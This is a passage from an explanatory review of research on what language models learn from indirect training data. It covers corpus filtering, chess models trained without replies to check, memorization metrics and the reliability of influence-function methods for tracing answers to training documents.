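| "Let alone" and three similar phrases | 91.9 | 97.6 | 93.7 | 9.3 |
| Those phrases, "more than" and "less than" | 84.9 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 11.2 |
| Every sentence with "let" or "alone" | 62.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 6.4 |

The models still did well on form after the researchers removed the phrase and its closest relatives, such as "much less" and "never mind". They failed on meaning even when nothing was removed, so the experiment doesn't show whether indirect examples could teach the meaning. GPT-4.1 got 94 percent right in a multiple-choice version, so the questions can be answered. The small models scored below chance, which would happen if they tended to favor one color regardless of the order, since they would pass with one order and fail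 with the other.

The scores for form may overstate what the filtered models learned. As a control, Scivetti and colleagues used a change that "let alone" allows, as in "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone you the red crate". A model that had learned this should score near 25 percent, because the change shouldn't affect "let alone" more than "and". The unfiltered models scored 37.5 percent, and the filtered models, trained without the four phrases, scored 58.1 percent. The filtered models seem to have penalized a correct use too, so their success may partly reflect a general penalty on unfamiliar phrases in complicated sentences.

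Models can also pass the first test without having seen either word. Those in the bottom row never had, and they scored 62.9 percent. Scivetti and colleagues suggest that "and" may be slightly less natural after a negative, where English often uses "or". The other two scores fell sharply, so the models that had seen "let" and "alone" only in other uses probably relied on what they had learned from those uses. But a model can do little with words it has never seen, so the drop doesn't show what the other models had learned.

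### Which of the remaining sentences matter

Dai and colleagues looked for the sentences that make up for the missing examples. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on the Wikipedia corpus and ranked its sentences with an influence function, which estimates how a model's output would change if a training text counted more or less in training. For each of the 15 phenomena, they set aside the sentences that the filter catches and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They then trained new models without these sentences. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The drop was larger for every phenomenon in all five models.

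Some of these sentences are very close to the missing examples. One test asks whether a model prefers "this sketch" to "this sketches", and one of the most influential sentences is "It is not positioned to compete with those products." The filter for this test removes only sentences that contain the test's nouns, and "products" isn't one of them. A model that passes has extended the rule to new nouns, but its training data still contained plenty of examples of the rule.

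Other influential sentences are less similar to the test sentences. In the test sentence about adults who left Victoria, "themselves" has to agree with "adults" despite the clause in between. One influential sentence for this phenomenon, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the pronoun but no such clause. A model that learned the rule from this sentence would have to apply it to a more complicated structure, so success on the test sentence is better evidence of a procedure.

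The filters may also miss direct examples. Dai and colleagues didn't check the influential sentences by hand, so they don't know how many the filters missed, though Patil and colleagues deliberately made the filters broad. Some of the largest drops were in phenomena that the models had barely learned, including one on which they scored 31 percent before any removal.

### Chess models never trained to answer check

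Chess avoids some of these problems because a program can identify every example exactly. A king under attack is in check, and the player must immediately move the king, capture the attacker or block its path. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. The player to move is in check in about 7 percent of positions in these games.

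The researchers used a method called target thinning, which keeps the whole game in the text but counts only a fraction *f* of the replies to check in the training loss. With *f* = 0, the model still reads the replies as part of the game, but training never adjusts its weights to make them more probable. The researchers compared models with the same background loss (the loss on all other moves), so that a difference in handling check wouldn't just reflect general skill. Removing an equal share of random moves from the loss didn't delay the skill.

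At 64 million weights, the model with *f* = 0 gave 48 percent of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2 percent for the fully trained model. But when Marosi and Antal considered only the legal replies, the *f* = 0 model's highest-ranked reply matched the move actually played in 64 percent of positions. The fully trained model's matched in 68 percent, and a random legal reply would match in 30 percent.

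The 64 percent measures only how well the model could tell which legal reply a player would prefer, because the researchers had already excluded the illegal moves. A model that had learned nothing about check could do this fairly well if it had learned which moves are generally good or common. The result shows that much of what makes a good reply carries over from other positions, but not that the model had learned to get out of check.

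### Games in which no check occurs

Target thinning leaves replies to check in the model's training input. Marosi and Antal therefore trained other models only on the roughly 9 percent of games in which nobody is ever in check. They tested these models on the first check in each of 1,704 new games. No training game contained a reply to check, so the models couldn't have retrieved one.

This experiment also included a better test of whether the models recognized legal replies. The researchers found pairs of boards on which a piece could make the same two moves, but one move was legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. A model passed if it preferred the legal move on both boards. A model that ignored the board would always prefer the same move and score zero, while one that guessed separately on each board would score 25 percent. Here are the results for models with 64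 million weights, in percent.

| Training | Probability of legal moves | Played move ranked first among legal replies | Legal move preferred on both boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games without check | 50.7 | 66.6 | 74.9 |
| All games, no training on replies to check | 44.7 | 67.6 | 71.0 |
| All games, full training | 90.8 | 71.1 | 97.2 |

Always choosing the legal reply most common in the training games would match the move played 40.5 percent of the time, so this is a fairer baseline for the middle column than random choice. The last column is stronger evidence. The models trained without any checks preferred the legal move on both boards in 65 percent of pairs at the smallest size (9.7 million weights) and in 78 percent at 163 million. Many pairs share a game, and when each game appeared in only one pair, the range was 57 to 72 percent.

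The first two rows also show that training on replies to check gave the thinned model no clear advantage. The model trained without any such replies did slightly better on the pairs, although it had also trained on more moves.

The models probably learned something about legality from positions where the king was not in check. A player can never move the king onto an attacked square or expose it by moving a piece that shields it. Legal games contain no such moves, so a model trained on them can learn to avoid exposing the king, and the same rule applies when the king is already in check. The models evidently applied the rule only partly, because they still gave about half of their probability to illegal moves.

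Further training also carried over poorly from one kind of reply to check to another. A knight jumps over other pieces, so nothing can block its check. Marosi and Antal trained the smallest model on 3,072 replies to knight checks, and the probability of legal moves at new knight checks rose from 57 to 90 percent. In positions where the only legal replies were blocks, the probability fell from 39 to 35 percent, the same change as after training on ordinary moves. Training on blocks instead raised it to 89 percent. The model seems to have learned from the knight checks to move the king or capture the knight, rather than to find any move that ends the attack. However, they did only one training run for each kind of reply.

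### How much the rest of the corpus contributes

Marosi and Antal also derived a formula for how much a skill suffers when a model trains on only some of its examples. Let *q* be the probability of legal replies divided by the probability of legal replies plus moves that leave the king attacked. The odds of a legal reply are then *q*/(1 − *q*). The derivation treats a model's prediction as a weighted mixture of what it learns from the skill's own examples and from the rest of the corpus, which makes the odds linear in *f*:

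odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0).

Here odds(1) comes from a fully trained model and odds(0) from one trained on none of the replies, all at the same background loss. The corpus support, *τ*, measures what the rest of the corpus contributes, in units of what the skill's own examples add. Its definition is

*τ*/(1 + *τ*) = odds(0)/odds(1).

Dividing the first equation by odds(1) gives *f* + (1 − *f*) × *τ*/(1 + *τ*), which simplifies to (*f* + *τ*)/(1 + *τ*). The change in the log odds is therefore

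ln((*f* + *τ*)/(1 + *τ*)).

Suppose a model trains on a tenth of the replies, so *f* = 0.1. With *τ* = 0.15, the change is ln(0.25/1.15), or about −1.53. With *τ* = 0.015, it is about −2.18. If full training would give *q* = 90 percent, training on a tenth of the replies would give about 66 percent with *τ* = 0.15 and about 50 percent with *τ* = 0.015.

These values of *τ* are close to those that Marosi and Antal measured early and late in training. *τ* fell because the odds of a legal reply rose fivefold in fully trained models but only 1.5-fold in models trained on none of the replies. The contribution of the rest of the corpus grew during training, but it became smaller relative to what the fully trained models learned.

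The formula applies to a single position. Because positions differ in difficulty, the overall score changes only about 55 to 67 percent as much. With this correction, the formula predicted an average change of −1.03 for the smallest models with *f* = 0.1, and the measured change was −1.07. The typical error over 15 thinned models of this size was 0.039. This is a good test because the researchers calculated *τ* from models trained on all or none of the replies and fitted nothing to the thinned models.

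The derivation is less well supported than the predictions. It allows *τ* to differ between positions, but using each position's own value instead of a common one raised the typical error to 0.20. The formula also did much worse on most of the other skills tested, with typical errors of 0.26 to 1.7, unless its parameters were fitted to the results.

A large part of the corpus support came from closely related examples. The models had never trained on replies to check, but they had trained on another case of the same rule, in which the king is not in check but a move could expose it. When the researchers removed those positions from training, the estimated support fell by 63 percent. Removing a random 29 percent of positions lowered it by only 33 percent.

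### Is the head start specific to the skill?

Marosi and Antal next resumed training with the replies to check back in the data. They measured how much data each model needed before it assigned 60 percent of its probability to legal moves. The most advanced models that had never trained on the replies needed less than 1 percent as much data as a new model of the same size. The figure is 3.1 to 7.5 percent if it includes the 50 steps that restarted training, which contained none of the withheld replies.

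In the model with 64 million weights, the first million tokens moved a third of the probability away from moves that left the king in check, mostly to king moves. The ranking of the legal replies hardly changed. The model could already roughly tell which of them were good, and the restored examples mainly taught it to rule out illegal moves.

But a well-trained model might learn any new rule quickly, so the researchers made a control rule by applying one fixed permutation to the names of the moves, which replaced each correct reply with a different, arbitrary move. A new model needed the same amount of data, to within 6 percent, to learn either rule. Models that had already trained on the rest of the corpus needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the permuted rule as for the true one, so their head start was at least partly specific to real chess.

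Part of this ratio may come from interference instead. The permuted rule uses familiar move names in an unfamiliar way, like the swapped digits in the experiment by Yan and colleagues, and only a trained model has to overcome what it has learned about them. Still, general progress from earlier training made even this arbitrary rule easier to learn. In one small model, the true rule took 0.8 percent of the data needed from scratch, and the permuted rule took 12.7 times as much, or about 10 percent.

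A head start doesn't show that the skill is a procedure either. Marosi and Antal repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and country capitals, which a model can only recall. They removed the capital from the loss when it appeared shortly after its country's name, then restored it. By the end of the original training, the model needed 12 times as much data to learn a scrambled list of capitals as the true one. A new model needed only 1.3 times as much. Other text connects Paris with France without putting "Paris" shortly after "France", so the rest of a corpus can support recall as well as computation.

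The withheld skill was not simply hidden in the models. The researchers compared them with models that had learned to respond to check and then lost the skill through further training. Starting from the same score, the models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to reach the target. After some methods of removal, the skill also came back when the training data contained no replies to check. Models trained to make the correct replies less probable recovered most of the skill within 12 steps of training on other moves, whereas the others barely changed.

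A model can still score near zero on a skill after making a lot of progress toward learning it. One model learned to write molecules as text, in a notation that uses digits to mark where a ring of atoms closes. Without training on these digits, it gave the correct one a probability of 0.04 percent. Two training steps after the researchers restored them, the probability was 36 percent.

### A programming language that came back

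Filtering the corpus changes only a language's rarity, whereas tests with esoteric languages such as Brainfuck also change the difficulty. Marosi and Antal trained a model of 7 billion parameters on a corpus with only 3 percent of the usual amount of Rust. The model predicted terms specific to Rust with 52 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. When they continued training the filtered model on the unfiltered corpus, it closed half of this gap after 9.4 million tokens, 2.1 percent of the 450 million that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

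That figure leaves out the Rust that slipped past the filter. When that Rust is counted, the filtered model had been trained on 28 percent as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy, a much smaller saving. The filtered model also took longer to learn to write working code than to predict Rust terms. At first, 18 percent of its programs compiled, meaning they were valid Rust, compared with 45 percent for the unfiltered model. After another 126 million tokens, still only 20 percent compiled, and after 500 million, 37 percent did. The researchers trained only one such model.

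For smaller models, researchers removed every training document they had identified as about astronomy, written in Chinese or containing Rust code. Once the documents were restored, 11 of the 12 models needed 1.9 to 7.5 percent as much relevant text as a new model to close half of the gap. This reduction therefore doesn't depend on examples deliberately left in the training data, though it could depend on documents that the labels missed.

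### Removing a whole subject

A broad filter also removes many of the related examples. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text without its medical content. One method deleted whole documents, while another replaced only the medical tokens with markers.

The largest model trained with the second method predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, that fraction was about a 30th. Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but their scores on science and other subjects outside biology and medicine didn't noticeably fall.

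These models had far less success without the examples than the chess models did. One reason may be the breadth of the filter. Another may be the subject, since nobody can work out a drug's name from general principles the way a player can work out a reply to check from the rules of chess. We can't infer from the exam scores how an unfiltered model answers medical questions, because withholding the text prevents a model from learning medical reasoning as well as medical facts.

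Rathi and Radford also left the medical tokens in the text but excluded them from the loss, as in target thinning with *f* = 0. In the largest models, restoring the medical knowledge took about four times as much fine-tuning data after replacing the tokens as after only excluding them from the loss. A model can therefore still learn from tokens that it reads but never has to predict, even though reading the replies made little difference in chess. Studies that use target thinning need a second model that never sees the examples, like the ones trained on games without check.

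The filters for medical text were imperfect too. The program that picked out medical tokens disagreed with the researchers' labels on 11 percent of tokens, though those labels also contained errors. When the researchers added random mistakes to the program's output, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They also point out that some text may improve a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge, and a filter based on subject matter would miss it.

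Each new question about what a model learned from a particular text also requires another round of training. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to check their results, which took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors, although each model had only 67 million weights. They say they couldn't have run this check at a larger scale. Nobody could retrain a leading model for each document in its corpus, so researchers have to estimate the effect of removing a single text from its training data.

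## Tracing an answer back to training documents

Researchers can measure exactly how much a model depends on one text by training it once with the text and once without it, then comparing the results. Because this takes so much computation, they mostly use estimates that need less. Some measure whether a model has memorized a particular passage. Others rank training documents by how much they contributed to an answer. These rankings are the basis for a well-known argument that models solve simple maths problems by a procedure rather than by retrieval.

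### Training with and without one text

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so a fair comparison needs several models of each kind. The counterfactual memorization of a text *x* is the difference between two averages:

mem(*x*) = average score on *x* of models trained with *x* − average score on *x* of models trained without *x*.

The score can be the log probability a model gives to the second half of *x*, given the first half. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The model may have memorized that sentence, or it may only have learned that John Doe is a common placeholder name. In the second case, models trained without the sentence would score about as high, and mem(*x*) would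 be close to zero.

If a model can add, deleting one copy of 27 + 62 = 89 from its training text should make no difference to its answer. But the deletion should also make little difference if the model memorized the sum from a hundred other documents. A measured effect near zero therefore shows that the model didn't need that copy, not that it computed the answer.

Each text needs its own retrained models, which is why Tiwari and colleagues propose a measure that uses only the finished model. They divide the probability of the ending *s* after its own beginning *p* by its average probability after beginnings drawn at random from the training data:

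P(*s* | *p*) / P(*s*).

Suppose a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.3 after the murder sentence and 0.1 on average. The ratio is only 3 because the name is likely in many places. If a rare chemical name also had a probability of 0.3 after its own beginning but one in a million on average, the ratio would be 300,000, which suggests that the model associates the name with that beginning.

To check the measure, Tiwari and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text and retrained them without each of 50 chosen passages. Their measure had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, so it accounts for about half of the variation in the exact measure while needing less compute. An ordinary test calls a sequence memorized if the model gives it a high probability. When they applied their measure to the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, between 55 and 90 percent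 of such sequences had endings that were common anyway, so reproducing a training text word for word is weaker evidence of recall than it seems.

### Passages planted a known number of times

Researchers can also plant passages in the corpus and control how often a model sees each one. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained models with 3 billion weights on about 103 billion tokens, roughly 5 percent of them from old books. They first removed book excerpts that a model trained only on web text could already reproduce. They then sorted the rest into twelve groups of 2,810, balanced by how predictable the excerpts were, and repeated the excerpts between 1 and 128 times, depending on the group.

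To test recall, the researchers gave the model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 32. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 81 percent per token. Only about 1 percent of passages met this threshold in the ordinary model. Its recall rose with repetition, but each further repetition added less. A second model was trained to fill in the middle of a text as well as continue it. Its recall started lower and grew roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions. How well a model can recite a text therefore depends on the training task as well as on how often the text occurs.

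These methods measure recall of text, and recall can change without a change in skill. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) added 50 questions and their answers from each of five benchmarks to the training data. They then trained versions of six models with increasingly strong pressure to be confident about training text. Accuracy on the added questions rose with the pressure for every model and benchmark, while accuracy on 950 other questions from each benchmark stayed about the same.

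A skill such as addition is unlikely to depend on one passage, so testing recall passage by passage is of little use for studying it. Researchers need a way to score millions of documents for their effect on a new answer, even if none of them contains that answer.

### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates the effect of a document without retraining. It starts from the fact that training looks for the weights, written *θ*, that minimize the average loss over *N* documents:

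*J*(*θ*) = (*L*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *θ*) + … + *L*(*x<sub>N</sub>*, *θ*)) / *N*.

Now give one document *x* a small extra weight *ε*, so that training minimizes *J*(*θ*) + *εL*(*x*, *θ*) instead. At the minimum, a tiny change to any of the model's weights leaves the total loss unchanged. In symbols,

∇*J*(*θ*) + *ε*∇*L*(*x*, *θ*) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry for each weight in the network. As *ε* grows from zero, the minimum moves, and the equation has to remain true. Differentiating it with respect to *ε* at *ε* = 0 gives

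*H* × d*θ*/d*ε* + ∇*L*(*x*, *θ*) = 0, and therefore d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*x*, *θ*).

*H* is the Hessian, a table that records how the slope for each weight changes as every weight moves. This equation gives the change in the model. To get the change in an answer, let *f*(*θ*) be the answer's log probability and apply the chain rule:

influence of *x* = d*f*/d*ε* = −∇*f*(*θ*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*x*, *θ*).

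The T means the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products are summed. A positive score means giving the document more weight would make the answer more probable. Removing the document corresponds to *ε* = −1/*N*.

A model with a single weight, *θ*, shows how accurate the estimate is. Let the "documents" be the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and let the loss on each document *x* be ½(*θ* − *x*)<sup>2</sup>. The best *θ* is their average, 5, and the Hessian is 1. For the document 8, the slope is 5 − 8 = −3, so d*θ*/d*ε* is 3. Removing it should change *θ* by 3 × (−1/4) = −0.75, to 4.25. Retraining on 2, 4 and 6 gives 4. The estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size. Its relative error in this example is 1/*N*, which would be negligible with a million documents.

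The Hessian matters because the rest of the corpus constrains some weights more than others. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply along one weight as along another, and the two don't interact, a document with the same gradient for both will move the second weight 100 times as far. A method that only compares gradients would miss this difference.

For a model with 7 billion weights, the full Hessian has about 49 quintillion entries, far too many to calculate or store. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which works on models of up to 52 billion weights, when the previous record was 300 million. EK-FAC treats the layers of the network as independent and compresses each layer's part of the Hessian. It still requires estimating about 70 billion numbers for the 7-billion-weight model.

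The derivation also assumes training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop before then. Away from a minimum, the Hessian may have no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant to its diagonal, which is called damping. The estimate then measures something somewhat different from the effect of removing the document and retraining.

### Facts and reasoning in two Cohere models

Ruis and colleagues used this method in 2024 to investigate where models get their answers to reasoning questions. They studied two versions of Cohere's Command R model, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion, both pretrained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions that it had to work through step by step. Half of the reasoning questions involved finding the slope of a line through two points. The other half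 were two-step arithmetic problems for the smaller model and simple equations for the larger one. The researchers chose problem types that the models got right at least 80 percent of the time.

They then scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on every response. The documents were 512 tokens each and sampled evenly across training. If a model retrieves its answers, documents containing those answers should rank near the top.

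Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 percent of the larger model's. For the question about the tallest mountain, the answer appeared in the documents ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh. For reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model, both times with the steps in separate documents, and never for the larger model.

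The answers to the reasoning questions might have been missing from the sample, so the researchers searched part of it. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained the answer to a step but did not rank in the top 500. For example, a document containing 4 + 5 = 9 ranked 2,140th for the problem (5 + 4) * 2. This is good evidence that the arithmetic answers were present but had little influence. The evidence is weaker for the slope problems and equations, where they found the answers to only three such steps in total.

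Documents that showed how to solve such problems did rank highly. Code or mathematics for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A set of practice exercises on the order of operations ranked second for (5 − 3) * 12 and in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. It contains the expression 5 − 3, but that can't explain its influence on most of the other questions.

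The researchers measured this overlap by correlating the scores of all 5 million documents for each pair of questions. The scores for two factual questions were usually almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger. The scores for two reasoning questions of the same type were often much more strongly correlated. Twenty questions form 190 pairs, and the table shows how many of those pairs were more strongly correlated than any pairing of a question of that type with an unrelated question.

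| Type of question | Model | Pairs above that level, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion weights | 138 |
| Slopes | 7 billion weights | 120 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion weights | 84 |
| Equations | 35 billion weights | 34 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on procedural knowledge from many documents instead of retrieving answers. They make an exception for the equations, where they attribute most of the correlation to superficial similarities.

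### Could stored answers produce the same pattern?

Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, and Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on a more general set of documents when reasoning. But a memorized answer can also depend only slightly on each of many documents. If a thousand documents state that 7 − 4 = 3, removing any one of them should change very little, even if the model has memorized the sum. If only two do, removing either one might have no effect, even though removing both would erase the answer. Adding up the scores of single documents can therefore badly underestimate their combined influence. Individual documents would also have as little influence on a model that uses a set of heuristics, each learned from many examples, as on one that uses a textbook procedure.

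However, if many documents containing 7 − 4 = 3 each contributed only a little, that would explain their low scores better than their low ranks, because they should still rank above documents that don't help at all. Everest's height is also all over the web, and documents that state it ranked near the top.

A more serious problem is that each score covers the whole response. A worked answer to a slope problem consists largely of phrases such as "change in y" and "change in x". A document that teaches a model to write those phrases might outrank one containing 47 − 28 = 19, even if the model recalled that difference. The paper's examples suggest that wording matters. In the smaller model, the correlation was 0.94 for two arithmetic problems whose solutions had nearly identical wording, and 0.49 for two others whose solutions had less similar layouts. Ruis and colleagues note that the numbers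 hardly seem to affect the correlations.

The researchers tried to rule out wording as the explanation by using control questions that resemble the reasoning questions but contain the answer, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" For the smaller model, influence scores for this question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for real slope questions, compared with 0.32 among the real slope questions, so mentioning slopes isn't enough to produce the higher correlation. But the response to the control question is short and never works through the formula, so it doesn't match the wording of a real solution. A stricter test would hold the preceding text fixed, measure influence on the digits alone, and compare the correct digits with wrong ones.

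A slope problem with four two-digit coordinates has about 66 million versions, so the model is unlikely to have seen whole problems in its training text. But each step subtracts one two-digit number from another, and there are only 8,100 such subtractions. The most plausible explanation that mixes recall and computation is that the model learned the sequence of steps as a procedure and recalls the results of some subtractions. The ranking of documents doesn't rule this out. It also doesn't show whether the procedure is narrow or general, because every question used arithmetic under the usual rules.

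### What the scores leave out

The sample of 5 million documents contains 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of what the models trained on. If the models relied on rare documents for reasoning, the sample could have missed nearly all of them. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the highly ranked documents were so relevant. A model also seems unlikely to depend on rare documents to subtract small numbers, since such subtractions must be among the most common calculations on the web.

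The scores also count mainly the feed-forward layers and treat the attention heads as fixed. This is a problem for arithmetic, which can depend on attention heads. In Gemma-2 9B, for instance, Ye and colleagues traced the last step of a false addition rule to six of them. Ruis and colleagues suggest that attention may determine the numbers in a response, which would explain why the numbers had so little effect on the scores. If so, the method is weakest on the numbers, the part of the answer that matters most for telling recall from computation.

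The models that wrote the responses had also been fine-tuned, but the scores cover only pretraining documents, so this method would miss any solved problems in the fine-tuning data.

Some of the rankings look like noise. For one slope question, the most influential document in the larger model was a page about a 1946 lunar eclipse seen from an island in Kiribati. Ruis and colleagues found no other top-ranked document as irrelevant as this, but unrelated documents appeared more often in the larger model's rankings. Influence was also more concentrated in a few documents for that question than for any other. In general, influence in the larger model was slightly more concentrated for reasoning than for facts, although one would expect the opposite if reasoning drew on a broader set of documents.

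An influence function estimates a training example's effect on a response's probability, not on accuracy. To check whether highly ranked examples also affect accuracy, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading comprehension test that includes some arithmetic, and measured its accuracy on 50 questions. They then removed some of the examples and fine-tuned again, five times for each condition.

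| Examples removed | At random | Ranked highest by gradients alone | Ranked highest by influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 56% | 44% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |

The highly ranked examples clearly mattered more than random ones, and results on a second reading test were similar. The advantage over comparing gradients was smaller. But the researchers ran this check on a few thousand fine-tuning examples, not millions of pretraining documents, and removed hundreds of examples at a time. They say that repeating it on a subset of the pretraining data would be extremely expensive.

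### Do influence functions work on large models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mostly answer no to the question in their title, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* In one experiment, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples and a larger number of harmless ones. The resulting model gave harmful answers to about 90 percent of harmful requests, while a model trained only on harmless examples almost never did, so the harmful examples were evidently responsible. When harmful examples made up half of the data, three influence methods picked one of them as the most influential more than 90 percent of the time. When harmful examples made up 8 percent, the methods succeeded between 0.1 and 7.3 percent of the time, no better than picking at random. Comparing the model's internal states on the training example and the text being traced takes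 much less computation and succeeded 97.7 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has reached a minimum and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in weights need not produce a matching change in behavior. Their results were better on arithmetic problems involving ten kinds of calculation, where the top-ranked training example was of the same kind as the test problem 94 to 99 percent of the time. They didn't test EK-FAC, the approximation behind the Cohere results, so the failures they found may not apply to it.

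In that experiment, the researchers knew which examples had caused the behavior. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that studies of pretraining data, including the one by Ruis and colleagues, had not checked whether top-ranked documents contain what the model learned from. To check this, they trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that show a grammatical pattern, and did the same kind of comparison for facts. If only the model trained with those sentences passed a test of the pattern, they knew it had learned the pattern from them, and could check whether influence functions gave those sentences high scores.

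They also calculated a contrast, which the slope problems lack. For a correct sentence such as "The boy hurt himself" and a wrong one ending in "herself", they subtracted each document's influence on the wrong sentence from its influence on the correct one. This cancels out most of what the two sentences share. The documents with high scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself, and how often they did varied with the method and the task. If an answer is missing from the top-ranked documents, it is therefore risky to infer that the model didn't retrieve it, because the documents that taught the fact may rank below others that are more loosely related to it.

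### Disagreement between methods

A simpler way to rank documents than influence functions is to search for training texts that share words with the answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that this does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) compared several attribution methods in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. For each method, they trained a small model for one extra step on the passages the method ranked highest, then measured how much the probability of a generated sentence changed. For sentences about facts, the top passage from a word search changed the probability by 159 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for the top passage from TrackStar, a gradient-based method, and 1.6 percent for a random passage. A sentence that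 states a fact tends to share words with its source, which gives the word search an advantage. For sentences in the style of various authors, the researchers' own method did best when they used the top 20 passages. Their method adjusts the model to make the sentence more likely and less likely, and looks for the training passages whose loss changes most.

An extra training step on a passage measures what the passage adds to a finished model, which can differ from the effect of leaving it out of training entirely. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also retrained from scratch without the top-ranked passages. Removing the passages chosen by their own method again had the largest effect, but they had the resources to test only four sentences. Measuring the effect of removing a single example is even more demanding, because randomness in training can hide it. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs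 of a small GPT-2 model to measure the effects of removing 50 examples.

Different attribution methods often produce rankings with little in common. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, internal states, a separate model's judgment of similarity, or shared words. Agreement was low between methods that used different kinds of information and moderate within each kind. Low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and two methods could both be right about different senses of influence. Still, a single ranking isn't enough to support a claim about which documents a model relied on.

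The Cohere results also warrant caution. For the 36 questions that both models answered, the average correlation between their document scores was only 0.02. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the larger model draws on different, more abstractly related data. Noise or chance effects of a particular training run would also lower the correlation.

### Single documents and kinds of documents

The best evidence on this last possibility comes from an arithmetic experiment that used retraining to check the tracing. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch on an even mix of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that multiply and then add. The test problems add and then multiply, as in (7 + 45) × 3. No training example had that order, yet the larger model solved all 200 test problems,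 so it can't have recalled them whole.

To trace this skill back to training data, the researchers used MAGIC, which works backward through the actual training steps instead of assuming that training has reached a minimum. They then removed sets of 512-token training blocks, retrained, and correlated the predicted changes in loss with the real ones, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking. Over the smaller model's whole training run, the calculation failed because its numbers grew too large, and a corrected version reached only 0.17 to 0.22, close to chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in the larger model, it reached 0.86 to 0.99. Comparing gradients at a single point in training gave correlations near zero.

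Even accurate rankings of single blocks held only for one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new ranking of the same blocks was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations from −0.01 to 0.09. Patterns by type of text did carry over between runs. For instance, worked examples and single sums were consistently overrepresented among the most influential blocks.

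They were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so a high score doesn't mean a kind of text is useful overall. To measure the overall effect, the researchers went back to a point in training when the larger model solved only 17 of the 200 problems, then continued training without one kind of text.

| Text removed | Problems solved afterwards, out of 200 |
|---|---|
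| Random blocks | 148 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |
| Arithmetic as code | 139 |
| Single sums | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The last row appears to support the idea that models learn procedures from demonstrations. But the worked examples were also the only text in the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them to learn how to write its answers. Removing either the code or the procedures described in words made little difference, even though both contained the same sort of calculation.

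These results make the broad finding from the Cohere models more credible than any individual ranking. In both models, documents on calculating slopes ranked near the top for most of the 20 slope questions, and that pattern is less likely to be an accident of one training run than the position of a particular page. But it doesn't establish what would happen without those documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the 10 percent of documents that an influence function ranked as contributing most to a small model's toxic language. Toxicity fell by no more than 10 percent. Function words shared by toxic and harmless text, along with isolated odd tokens, had distorted the document scores. When the researchers scored individual tokens instead and corrected for both problems, toxicity fell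 to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

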